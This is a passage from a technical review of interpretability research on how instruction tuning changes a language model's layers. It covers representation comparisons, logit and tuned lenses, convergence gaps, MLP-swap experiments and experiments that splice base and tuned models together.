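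However, the GSM8K scores seem to depend heavily on the training setup, since the best result for the 32-billion-parameter model is lower than the best result for the 7-billion-parameter one. Part of the gap may also be luck, because 37.5% is the best of several placements compared with a single baseline. Zhao and colleagues also report that middle-layer training preserves more of the original model. On instruction prompts, the 13-billion-parameter base model had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 14.53. Perplexity was 14.54 after middle-layer training and 14.70, about 1% higher, after standard LoRA.

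Independent evidence also indicates that the layers that change most are not necessarily the most important for the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, then estimated the importance of every connection between components. For sentiment, they masked the words that carried a review's sentiment and recorded how each component's output changed. Multiplying that change by the gradient of the task score approximates the effect of patching the connection. The 400 most important connections preserved at least 90% of performance in every case. They clustered in certain layers, largely different from those where attention patterns and representations had changed most.

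This mismatch is partly expected, because a component can be essential to a task before and after tuning without changing. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring how much the change itself matters. After fine-tuning a model, they restored the old weights in a few neighbouring layers at a time and recorded how much the loss rose. The loss rose most around the layers that had transformed the text most before fine-tuning, as measured by low CKA with neighbouring layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these were layers 8 to 14 of 32. Across five chat models and five datasets, the rank correlation between CKA and the rise in loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. Training these layers also lowered the loss more than training others did.

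All five models had already been instruction-tuned. For the Llama 2 7B base model, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, so the rule may not apply to the first round of tuning, which is the subject of this report.

### Earlier accounts of the lower and middle layers

Before these studies, researchers had connected instruction tuning with the lower and middle layers. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA with Vicuna, an early chat model built on it, and Mistral with its tuned version. They estimated how much each word of a response depended on each word of the prompt, using gradients to approximate the effect of removing the prompt word. A prompt word got a high density score if it influenced many words of the response.

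Instruction words such as "Fix grammar errors" had a higher density in Vicuna than in LLaMA on all three sets of prompts, for example 1.56 against 1.27 on LIMA's test prompts. Within Vicuna, their density was also higher when the response followed the instruction (1.62) than when it did not (1.28). Each model wrote its own response, which weakens the comparison between models. For example, LLaMA might copy an email it was supposed to analyse, and the copied text would depend more on the email than on the instruction.

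Wu and colleagues also listed the pairs of words that each attention head's weights tend to connect, and checked whether tuning had added pairs containing 45 instruction verbs such as "write" and "classify". In layers 1 to 8 of LLaMA, 66% of the heads that had changed for a given instruction verb gained pairs, compared with 50% for ordinary verbs. Mistral's figures were 69% and 53%. In higher layers, neither model showed a statistically significant difference. The lists as a whole changed more in higher layers, so the most widespread changes were again in different layers from the changes most specific to instructions.

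*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023), which also studied the LLaMA family, compared attention on plain sentences with attention on the same sentences after an instruction. The difference shrank in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew in those of Vicuna and Alpaca, another tuned version. A meaningless prefix did not have this effect. These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues despite the apparent contradiction, because Wu and colleagues examined the heads' weights, while this study measured attention as the models processed text. If lower heads pick up the instruction more strongly, deeper heads will receive different states and can attend differently even if their own weights change little.

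Wu and colleagues extracted the 300 main directions of each layer's MLP output weights and had ChatGPT label each direction from its top words. From LLaMA to Vicuna, the share of directions suited to writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5%, the share suited to coding rose from 28.6% to 29.5%, and the share suited to translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. The split between grammar, meaning and other linguistic levels did not change significantly. They describe the changes in task shares as a rotation of pretrained knowledge toward users' tasks. However, the changes are small and depend on how ChatGPT labelled short word lists.

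In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on more than 60 language tasks together, and trained a separate specialist model on each task. They used CKA to measure how similar the multi-task model's hidden states were to each specialist's at the last token of each instruction. In layers 1 to 9, the multi-task model was less similar to the specialists on many tasks than the untuned model was. The researchers call these the shared layers because, in their view, these layers hold general features useful for all tasks. In layers 10 to 15, the transition layers, the multi-task model became very similar to all the specialists. It stayed fairly similar through layers 16 to 32, the refinement layers, whereas the untuned model became less similar to the specialists on tasks such as translation and summarisation.

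This map shows how closely the tuned model resembles the specialists, not how far it moved from its base. The multi-task model trained for up to 100,000 steps and the specialists for up to 10,000, so its early layers may differ from theirs partly because they had longer to change. Calling them "shared layers" assumes that the difference comes from learning many tasks together. On seven tasks that the multi-task model had not seen in training, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen could not identify any transition layers.

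### A patching experiment on preferences

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, used activation patching to locate the effects of preference training. For 80 prompts from a dataset in which people had marked one of two responses as better, he measured log p(better) − log p(worse). He then replaced the base Llama 3.2 1B's states at one layer with those of the tuned version and measured the difference again. It rose most when he patched the middle layers, while patching early or late layers had little effect. He concludes that the tuning acts through a narrow band of middle layers and a few directions within it.

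The weak effect of patching the late layers is puzzling. If a patch replaces the base model's state at every position after the last layer, only the base model's final normalisation and output matrix remain, so its predictions should be close to the tuned model's. A small effect there would mean that the tuned model favours the better responses only slightly more than the base model does. The larger effect of patching the middle layers would then exceed the difference between the two models, and could result from combining layers that don't match.

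The supporting analyses are also weak. Chaudhury used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. Only layer 8 of the 16 (numbered from 0) had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. A larger distance at that layer therefore went with a smaller gain, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the change there produces the preference. LASSO also tends to choose somewhat arbitrarily among correlated predictors, and distances at neighbouring layers are usually correlated.

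In another test, Chaudhury patched in only the four strongest components of the tuned model's states at layer 9, which had nearly the same effect as patching in the full states (161.6 against 160.3). These components come from the tuned model's states, not from the difference between the models, so they probably include a lot that both models share. The result therefore does not show that tuning changed only a few directions. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of preference training, because Chaudhury describes the tuned model as a product of SFT in one place and of DPO in others.

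### Why the answers differ

The pattern in these results is easier to see on a common scale of layer depth, from 0% at the input to 100% at the output.

| Study | What it measured | Depth singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B | Difference between base and SFT states | 88–100% |
| Zhao and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B | GSM8K score after training one segment | 20–40% |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Change between neighbouring layers, which tracks the loss from undoing tuning | 22–44% |
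| Wu and colleagues, LLaMA and Mistral | Instruction verbs in attention weights | 0–25% |
| Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, Llama 2 7B | Onset of similarity to single-task models | 28–47% |
| Chaudhury, Llama 3.2 1B | Distance between states as a predictor of patching effects | 50–56% |

Only studies that directly compare base and tuned states point to the end of the network. Studies that looked for where tuning has a particular effect, by training, undoing or patching it or by looking for instruction-related content, mostly point to the first half or the middle. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in what the studies measured. The evidence for usefulness favors the middle layers, though it is strongest for task fine-tuning and for further training of chat models.

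The measured difference also depends on the text used. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their states were similar at matching depths on web text, but the later layers differed on prompts from an instruction-following test. Using only web text would have suggested that tuning barely changed the model's representations. Averaging over all the tokens of a prompt could also hide changes concentrated at the last position, where the answer begins.

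Some training stages also change representations more than others. *PRISM* (2026) followed three models through mid-training, a stage of further training on selected data before post-training, and then through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left CKA above 0.998 at every layer on encyclopedia articles, web text and mathematics problems. Mid-training changed the representations more, and the pattern varied by model. Granite-3.3 changed most at the output layer on mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 changed most on web text, and Nemotron-H changed across a broad range of later middle layers. Findings about which layers change in one model at one training stage may therefore not apply to other models or stages.

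None of these comparisons shows whether the changes in the late layers themselves matter once the earlier layers have changed. Testing that requires running one model's late layers on the other model's states, as Zhou does in *Same Targets*.

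## How late in the layers the model settles on its next word

Comparing residual streams shows where a base model and its tuned version differ, but not how the difference affects the next word. To see that, researchers can convert the state at every layer into a provisional next-token prediction and track how it changes through the network. Two models that end on the same word may settle on it at different layers.

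### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The simplest method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A model normally applies its final normalisation and output matrix W only to the state after the last layer. The logit lens applies them to the state h_l after an earlier layer l:

p_l = softmax(norm(h_l) · W).

The result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing to the residual stream. When GPT-2 processed a text containing "GPT-3, an aut", an earlier layer's top continuation was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to "oregressive". In a passage where the correct next word was a repeat of "plasma", that word became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

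The logit lens assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one, and in some models they don't. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often just returned the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it systematically favoured some tokens over others until the end of the network. Their alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the state through a matrix A_l and a vector b_l that they train separately for each layer:

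p_l = softmax(norm(A_l h_l + b_l) · W).

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A_l and b_l to bring p_l as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna's chat text as one trained on Vicuna, which suggests that fine-tuning barely changed how the model encodes its provisional predictions.

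But the tuned lens can mislead too, because it can show words before the model has computed them. It learns to match the final output, so it can pick up that certain middle states usually lead to certain words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that it tends to "skip ahead" past intermediate steps.

Both lenses also express every state as a next-token prediction, although a state can hold other things. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a state affects the words a model might produce now or later. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers and the rest of the word only in the final layers. Those earlier layers would look far from the final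 prediction, even though "orange" was not a candidate for the next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the logit and tuned lenses show what a researcher can decode from a state, rather than what the later layers use.

### The convergence gap

Zhou measures how far each layer's prediction lies from the model's own final prediction, p_L:

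convergence gap at layer l = KL(p_l ‖ p_L).

This toy example uses three models, each with three layers and a vocabulary of two tokens, "Paris" and "The". Each model must choose one of these tokens as the first word of its answer to the France question. The table gives the probability of "Paris" at each layer, with the convergence gap in nats in brackets.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
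| A | 0.50 (0.51) | 0.80 (0.04) | 0.90 (0) |
| B | 0.50 (0.51) | 0.40 (0.75) | 0.90 (0) |
| C | 0.50 (1.61) | 0.80 (0.43) | 0.99 (0) |

For model B at layer 2, the gap is 0.4 · log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.1) = −0.32 + 1.08, or about 0.75. Models A and B end with the same prediction, but B still gives "The" the higher probability at layer 2, so it settles later. Model C makes the same predictions as A in the first two layers, but its gap at layer 2 is about ten times as large, only because its final prediction is more confident. Tuned models that ended with more confident predictions would therefore seem to settle later, even if tuning had not changed their earlier layers.

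### Tuned models settle later

Zhou compared the base and tuned versions of six models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen 3 4B. The tuned models received text in their chat templates, and the base models received plain text. In all six pairs, the tuned model's intermediate predictions stayed farther from its final prediction until later in the network.

To remove the effect seen in model C, Zhou matched tokens from the two models on the final prediction's confidence, its entropy, and its top token's lead over the second. Among matched tokens, the gap in the late layers was still larger in the tuned models, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens. The two lenses have different faults, so the fact that both show a larger gap is more convincing than either number.

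Two other checks measure changes between layers rather than distance from the final prediction. The first uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, to measure how much the prediction changes from one layer to the next. This divergence was 0.052 higher in the tuned models. The second counts how many times the top token changes in the remaining layers. The tuned models averaged 0.203 more changes.

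It is less clear how much the delay depends on the text and its format. Removing the chat template roughly halved the difference when both models processed the same responses. The tuned model had written those responses, so Zhou repeated the test with text from the base model. The next table gives the tuned model's late gap minus the base model's, in nats, averaged over four pairs. Matching on the final prediction also shrinks the difference, as the first two rows show.

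| Author of the text | Matched on final prediction | Tuned model with template | Tuned model without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | No | +1.18 | +0.55 |
| Tuned model | Yes | +0.55 | +0.20 |
| Base model | No | +0.61 | +0.43 |
| Base model | Yes | +0.03 | +0.01 |

When the base model wrote the text and Zhou matched the final predictions, the difference nearly disappeared. The matching was imperfect, and the confidence interval for the version with the template runs from −0.18 to +0.23, so a modest delay is possible, but this comparison provides no evidence of one. Late settling may be mostly a feature of how tuned models process assistant-style answers, especially in their own chat format, rather than of how they process text in general.

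### Exchanging MLPs between the models

To find which layers produce the delay, Zhou exchanged blocks of MLPs between the two models while keeping the text fixed. Each block covered about 40% of the layers and overlapped with its neighbours. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early block was layers 0 to 12, the middle block 9 to 21 and the late block 19 to 31. Zhou then measured the convergence gap over the last fifth of the layers. Zhou left DeepSeek-V2-Lite out of the averages because it routes each token through a selection of MLPs, so exchanging them is a different intervention.

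Putting the tuned model's late MLPs into the base model increased the gap by 0.34 nats on average, while early and middle MLPs changed it by −0.03 and −0.05. Putting the base model's late MLPs into the tuned model reduced the gap by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.10 for early and 0.23 for middle MLPs. The late swaps moved the gap in the expected direction in all five families, but by widely varying amounts. The reduction was 1.02 nats in Qwen and 0.14 in OLMo.

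Almost any disturbance near the output might delay a model's predictions, so Zhou also made random changes of matched size in the late layers of the base model. These changes increased the gap by only 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the tuned MLPs in the same experiment. The delay therefore depends on what the tuned MLPs learned, not just on how much they changed.

Even so, the comparison between early, middle and late blocks gives the late block an advantage. Only the late block includes the layers where Zhou measured the gap, so its effect is direct, whereas an early block's effect has to pass through many unchanged layers. Exchanging a block also changes the hybrid's final prediction, so part of the effect could come from a change in final confidence, as in model C.

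A second round of exchanges, with six different blocks, gave weaker results. The tuned model's late MLPs increased the base model's gap by only 0.07 nats, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.19. The reverse exchange still reduced the tuned model's gap by 0.63 nats, but exchanging a block just before the late one also reduced it, by 0.38. The late MLPs seem to be needed for much of the tuned model's delay, but they do not reliably produce it in a base model. Zhou describes them as the strongest place to intervene among those tested, not as a separate module for following instructions. The exchanges do not show how much the late changes depend on changes in earlier layers.

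Zhou tested whether the late MLPs affect behaviour in Gemma, the family with the largest effects when both directions are considered. The test replaced the tuned model's MLPs in layers 20 to 33 of 34 with the base model's, then had the model write responses of up to 512 tokens. On 225 prompts that called for an assistant's manner, judges who did not know which model was which preferred the intact tuned model 94.7% of the time. Replacing the late MLPs lowered the average score for answering like an assistant from 4.73 to 3.93 and compliance with requested formats from 57% to 41%. When the early MLPs were replaced instead, the average score for answering like an assistant was 4.75.

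Knowledge and reasoning held up better. Accuracy went from 51.7% to 48.3% on MMLU and from 85.0% to 92.5% on reasoning problems, but the tests had only 60 and 40 questions, so the changes are only two and three answers. The late MLPs seem to matter more for Gemma's manner than for its knowledge. However, replacing them changes much more than the timing of predictions, so the test does not show that settling later makes the answers better.

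### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

A large convergence gap can occur whether the earlier prediction was wrong or merely vague. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) looked for middle layers that favour a wrong answer, using 278 pairs of short contexts. The contexts in each pair differ in one detail, such as a negation, which switches the right answer from one candidate word to the other.

At each layer, Deng subtracts the second candidate's logit from the first's in each context, then subtracts one difference from the other. This cancels out any general tendency to favour one candidate. Suppose the candidates are "yes" and "no", and at a middle layer "yes" leads by 2 when an action is allowed and by 3 when it is forbidden. The result is 2 − 3 = −1, so the detail has moved the prediction in the wrong direction. The wrong-dip is Deng's term for the largest such movement away from the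 model's final answer between 25% and 90% of the depth.

Deng found this pattern in a study of 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, even though the models' final answers were right on at least 97% of the pairs. The size of the dip depended heavily on the lens. A tuned lens trained on texts like the test items shrank it, while one trained on general text restored it. Deng's explanation is that the first lens had also learned the late correction, which would be another case of skipping ahead. For Llama, the logit lens overstated the dip, giving 0.72 when a more direct test gave 0.023.

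The direct test follows a method called Patchscopes. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a researcher inserts a state from one run into a second prompt that leads the model to put the state into words. Deng inserted middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and found that they made the model favour the wrong word. This is better evidence than a lens provides, because the model does the decoding. But the later layers can no longer draw on the original context, and, as with any patched state, the intervention may have caused part of the result.

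Using this test, Deng compared the dip in nine base models and their tuned versions.

| Model | Change in wrong-dip after tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +0.058 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 |

In Qwen2.5, tuning has no clear effect on the dip in the two smallest models but enlarges it substantially in models with 3 billion parameters or more. In Llama-3-8B, tuning reduces the dip. That reduction is statistically significant on its own (t = −2.31, p ≈ 0.02) but would not be after correcting for the nine pairs tested, and Llama's dip was close to zero to begin with. The change in Qwen3-8B is not significant. It is safer to conclude that tuning enlarges the dip in some families and not in others. Base models also have dips,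 so they already use late correction, and tuning made some models depend on it more.

To test whether the late layers do the correcting, Deng also removed what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. The answer changed on 11% of the items in the third with the largest dips and on none in the third with the smallest. The last layers therefore correct some answers, but on most of the items with the largest dips, the correction must have happened earlier or the model had another way to make it.

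### Training away the dip

Deng then fine-tuned base models with LoRA, using either ordinary SFT, which rewards only the right output, or SFT with an added penalty whenever the logit lens showed a lead for the wrong answer between 30% and 85% of the depth. Both methods reached at least 99.6% accuracy on new items, but they had opposite effects on the wrong-dip in the Qwen2.5 models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary SFT raised it from 0.129 to 0.360, while the penalty lowered it by 67%, to 0.043. In the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary SFT raised it from 0.230 to 0.378, while the penalty lowered it by 70%, to 0.068. Deng measured these dips by transplanting states, so the reductions don't just show that the model was trained to satisfy the logit lens.

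The difference also affected how well the model tolerated compression. When Deng compressed the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter model by keeping only the strongest singular directions of their weights, accuracy averaged 94.3% after training with the penalty and 87.2% after ordinary SFT. Accuracy was higher with the penalty in all three training runs, though not significantly in one. Ordinary SFT did not enlarge the dip in Llama-3-8B, so this side effect varies by model family, as does the effect of the released tuning.

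### Does settling later mean more processing?

Within a single model, predictions often settle later on harder items. For each test item, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top prediction stopped changing and the point in training after which its answer stayed fixed. On all eleven tasks, items learned later in training also tended to settle at later layers, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that models settle on function words early and need later layers for content words, facts and reasoning.

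A tuned model that settles later than its base doesn't necessarily reason more deeply. Deng's two training methods produced equally accurate models, and the one that leaned further towards wrong answers in its middle layers was also more fragile under compression. A tuned model's late layers may also be adjusting tone and format, as the Gemma test suggests. Or its middle layers may hold more content that isn't a next-token prediction, like the citrus fruits, though no one has tested whether this explains Zhou's result. Late settling can also come from changes to early layers, because these can leave more for later layers to correct.

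Late layers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave tuned models a text with clear evidence against a person, for example that a babysitter had been a bad influence, and asked whether the person was untrustworthy. The models sometimes correctly answered "yes" about a man but answered "no" about a transgender woman described in the same words. In 30 such failures per model, the logit lens showed a middle layer favouring the correct "yes" in 87% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 50% for Mistral-7B and 97% for Gemma-3-27B. The paper contrasts this with 0% for pairs that the models answered correctly, but that figure was guaranteed because a case could count only if the final answer was wrong.

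A more informative result came from switching off ten attention heads, which corrected 83% of Llama's failures and 80% of Mistral's and left nearly all of the previously correct answers unchanged. It corrected only 17% of Gemma's failures. The late drop in support for "yes" was also much larger in the tuned models than in their base versions, although the two received different prompt formats. In these cases the tuned models settled late because heads acting on the prediction overrode an answer that the evidence supported.

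## How earlier and later layers share the new work

The late MLPs of a tuned model can delay a base model's predictions, as Zhou showed by exchanging them, but every late layer works on what the earlier layers pass to it. The changed late layers might produce the tuned model's answers even on top of the base model's early layers, or they might need the different input that comes from early layers changed in the same training. The complete tuned model gives the same answers either way, so its outputs can't be used to tell which is true. Finding an important late layer inside the tuned model doesn't help either, because that layer always runs on the tuned model's own early layers. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou tests this by joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other.

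### Four combinations

The test splits the base model (B) and the tuned model (T) at the same depth, about 60% of the way through. The residual stream at the split is the early state, U, and the remaining layers are L. U and L can each come from either model, which gives four combinations.

Both models receive the same plain prompt, without a chat template, and write the same text until their top choices for the next token differ. For the France question, the tuned model might choose "Paris" and the base model "What", the start of another question. In each combination, Zhou then measures the margin

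Y(U, L) = logit of the tuned model's token − logit of the base model's token.

Suppose the four margins are as follows.

| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base early state | −2 | −1 |
| Tuned early state | −0.5 | 3 |

The effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones is

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_T) − Y(U_B, L_B) = −1 − (−2) = 1 after the base state, and

Δ_T = Y(U_T, L_T) − Y(U_T, L_B) = 3 − (−0.5) = 3.5 after the tuned state.

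The upstream-dependence interaction is the difference between the two effects:

C = Δ_T − Δ_B = 2.5.

It is zero if the late change works equally well on either state, and positive if that change works better on the state from its own model.

C can also be read as an interaction, the part of the change that appears only when both halves come from the tuned model. In the example, replacing only the late layers raises the margin by 1, replacing only the early state raises it by 1.5, and replacing both raises it by 5, so the interaction is the remaining 2.5. Because this reading is symmetric, a positive C shows that the early and late changes depend on each other but not which of them adapted to the other.

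Zhou ran the test on five released pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the tuned late layers raised the margin by 2.439 logits when they received the tuned model's early state, but by 0.759, less than a third as much, when they received the base model's. The larger increase multiplies the odds of the tuned model's token against the base model's by about 11, while the smaller one roughly doubles them. The interaction is the difference between the two increases, 1.680 logits. It was positive in every pair, from 1.25 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.53 in Mistral 7B.

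The effect also extends to the choice of token. Replacing the late layers with the tuned ones changed the model's top token about as often after the base state (48.6% of cases) as after the tuned state (52.9%). But it made the tuned model's token the top choice in only 22.3% of cases after the base state, compared with 51.3% after the tuned state. When given the unfamiliar base state, the tuned late layers often moved the model to some other token.

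Such choices can affect the rest of an answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, Zhou forced Meta's tuned Llama to use either its own token or the base model's where the two models first disagreed about content, then let it continue normally. The tuned model's accuracy was 74.9% with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's. In the same test, the final Tülu 3 model scored 80.9% with its own token and 78.4% with the base model's.

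### Descendants of one base model

The size of the interaction varies widely among models trained from the same base. Zhou compared seven released models built on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,400 prompts and splitting each model at layer 19 of 32. For comparison, Zhou also trained two small adapters on code and biomedical text without instructions.

| Descendant of Llama 3.1 8B | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
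| OpenMath2, trained on mathematics solutions | −0.535 |
| Adapter trained on code | −0.002 |
| Adapter trained on biomedical text | +0.018 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | +0.458 |
| DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model | +1.391 |
| Meta's Instruct model | +1.570 |
| Hermes 3, a general assistant | +1.646 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | +1.732 |
| Tülu 3, final | +2.202 |

OpenMath2 is the most informative contrast. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.430 logits when they ran on the base model's early state and by 3.275 when they ran on OpenMath2's own, so the interaction was close to zero. This late change is large but works just as well on the early state of a model without the mathematics training, so base Llama's first 19 layers apparently already supply what OpenMath2's late layers use.

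This does not show that OpenMath2's mathematical skill is in its late layers, because the test scores only the first token on which the two models disagree, and in a worked solution that token may reflect only a choice of wording. Zhou checked a token's effect on later accuracy for Meta's model and Tülu 3, but not for OpenMath2.

The near-zero results for the adapters are harder to interpret. Both adapters learned something, since they reduced the loss on new text from their domains by nearly 5%. But the interaction is a difference in logits, so it will also be small if the late layers barely changed the margin on these general prompts. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical adapter's interaction rose to 0.283, so the result depends on the text as well as the model.

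In the Tülu 3 series, the interaction between earlier and later layers rose most with DPO, a stage that usually changes the weights far less than SFT does. This rise may not mean that preference training makes the layers depend more on each other. Each Tülu 3 model is compared with the base model at the tokens where the two disagree, so the tokens differ between rows. A stage that made the model more confident could also increase the margins, and therefore the interaction, without changing how the layers divide the work.

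### The same answers, requested in words or in codes

Because released models differ in many ways at once, Zhou also trained pairs of models that differ in one respect. Every training problem appeared with four forms of answer: plain text, the structured data formats JSON and XML, and the answer spelled backwards. One model was asked for each form in ordinary language, while the other was given an invented code, such as DAX, that the base model had never seen and that always stood for the same form. Both models had the same problems, correct responses, number of updates and LoRA settings, and their updates were nearly the same size.

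Zhou trained three such pairs from Qwen3-4B and three from Llama 3.1 8B. All the models learned the task, giving the requested form on at least 99.8% of new problems. The test then measured, at the first token of the response, the margin between the correct token and a fixed alternative that the base model favoured.

| Base model | Training run | Interaction, ordinary words | Interaction, invented codes | Shift |
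|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

Learning the codes increased the interaction in all six pairs, by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. These sizes are uncertain because each base model had only three runs, and the confidence intervals are 3.07 to 9.47 for Qwen and 2.11 to 6.70 for Llama. Zhou changed the alternative token partway through the analysis because the original rule had picked different tokens for the two models in nearly every case. When only the correct token's logit was used, the average increase was smaller for Qwen, at 2.15 with an interval that nearly reaches zero, and similar for Llama, at 4.13.

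The shift is in the expected direction. The base model's early layers can already represent a request for JSON, so new late layers can act on it. A code means nothing to the base model, so its early layers pass on little more than the identity of an odd string of letters. Some layers have to translate the code, and training can give part of that work to the early ones. Two models with the same answers and updates of the same size can divide the work differently, so the division can't be inferred from the outputs or the size of the update.

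Five of the six Llama models have negative interactions, so for Llama the codes mostly made the interaction less negative. A negative interaction can arise when either the early or the late changes are enough to produce the JSON answer, because adding the other set then contributes little. On this reading, Llama's early and late changes were redundant for familiar requests, and the codes reduced that redundancy.

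The experiment does not explain why the released chat models, which received ordinary wording, had positive interactions. Zhou suggests that general instruction tuning may require the early layers to do more to determine what kind of response the context calls for, but testing this would require another controlled experiment.

### Are the hybrids too unnatural to trust?

Hybrids never occur in normal use, and in this test a mismatch between their earlier and later layers could by itself produce a positive interaction. Suppose the mismatch disrupts both hybrids so much that they give the two tokens equal logits, so their margins are zero. If the tuned model favors its own token by 4 logits and the base model favors its own by 2.5, then Δ_B is 2.5, Δ_T is 4 and the interaction is 1.5. The interaction would be positive only because the tuned model is more confident than the base model.

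Zhou found that applying a fitted rotation between the two models' internal spaces left the average interaction almost unchanged, so a simple difference in coordinates does not explain it. The choice of cut does not explain it either, because the interaction was positive in all five model families at every depth tested. It averaged 1.67 logits with the cut at 40% of the depth, peaked at 1.80 at 50%, and fell to 0.84 at 90% and 0.34 before the final layer.

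Other checks tested whether the interaction depends on the choice of token. At random later disagreements, it was 56% as large as at the first one, so the effect is stronger at the first disagreement but not limited to it. When Zhou scored the same two tokens at positions before the models disagreed, the interaction was only 3% as large. It was 1.51 when the tuned model had written the preceding text itself and 1.49 when the base model had. For four Llama descendants, scoring fixed eight-token continuations also gave a positive result.

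These checks rule out several technical errors, but most of them could miss a poor fit between the two models' layers combined with a more confident tuned model. Laubrock tested whether such hybrids work at all by joining base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 7B, one of Zhou's five families, and of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model from Switzerland. Every hybrid predicted ordinary text about as well as a working model would. As a control, he had the hybrids judge whether factual statements were true, a task on which tuning had made little difference. Their scores were within or very close to the range of the two parent models.

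On the harder task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a textbook summary, the hybrids' scores were less regular. Laubrock scores these judgments by d′, a sensitivity measure that is 0 at chance and negative when a judge ranks the texts the wrong way round. Base Apertus scored 0.43 and its SFT version scored −0.04. A hybrid with the first eight layers from the SFT model and the rest from the base scored −0.50, worse than either parent. Another with only the first layer from the SFT model scored 0.73, better than either parent. Six of 18 Apertus hybrids and four of 18 OLMo hybrids scored reliably outside their parents' range.

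The models found the control task easy, but their authorship judgments were close to chance, so a small disturbance could change how they ranked the texts. The control therefore cannot show whether the strange scores came from the authorship task itself or from its difficulty. These results make it unlikely that Zhou's hybrids were simply broken, but they also show that joining layers from two models can create effects that neither model has on its own. The broad pattern across model families is more reliable than the exact effect size in logits.

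### When the base model's later layers can use the new state

Laubrock also found a case where tuning changed the earlier processing and the later layers needed no change. He asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. A simple classifier could read the answer from the internal states of every base model, but some base models did not use it. Base Apertus ranked true negated statements below false ones (d′ = −0.88), whereas the SFT version ranked them essentially perfectly.

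Laubrock then replaced the base model's layers with the SFT model's, starting from the first layer. With eight SFT layers, d′ rose to 1.21. With twelve, it reached 4.15, the highest score the test allowed, although the remaining 20 layers came from the base model. In the opposite hybrid, where the first 16 layers came from the base model, the SFT model's later layers could not repair the judgment, and d′ was −0.94. OLMo 2 showed much the same pattern, with the repair again depending on layers 9 to 16.

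The improvement came mainly from different token positions in the two models. In OLMo 2, transferring only the SFT model's states for the statement's own words into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, transferring those states never produced more than 23%, and the change was mostly in the positions after the statement, where the model computes its answer. By about the middle of the network, those later positions carried the improvement in both models.

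OpenMath2's new late layers can use the base model's early state. Negation in Apertus is in a sense the reverse, because the base model's late layers can use Apertus's new early state. A general chat model appears to combine both kinds of change with others that work only together.

### Earlier tokens and later tokens

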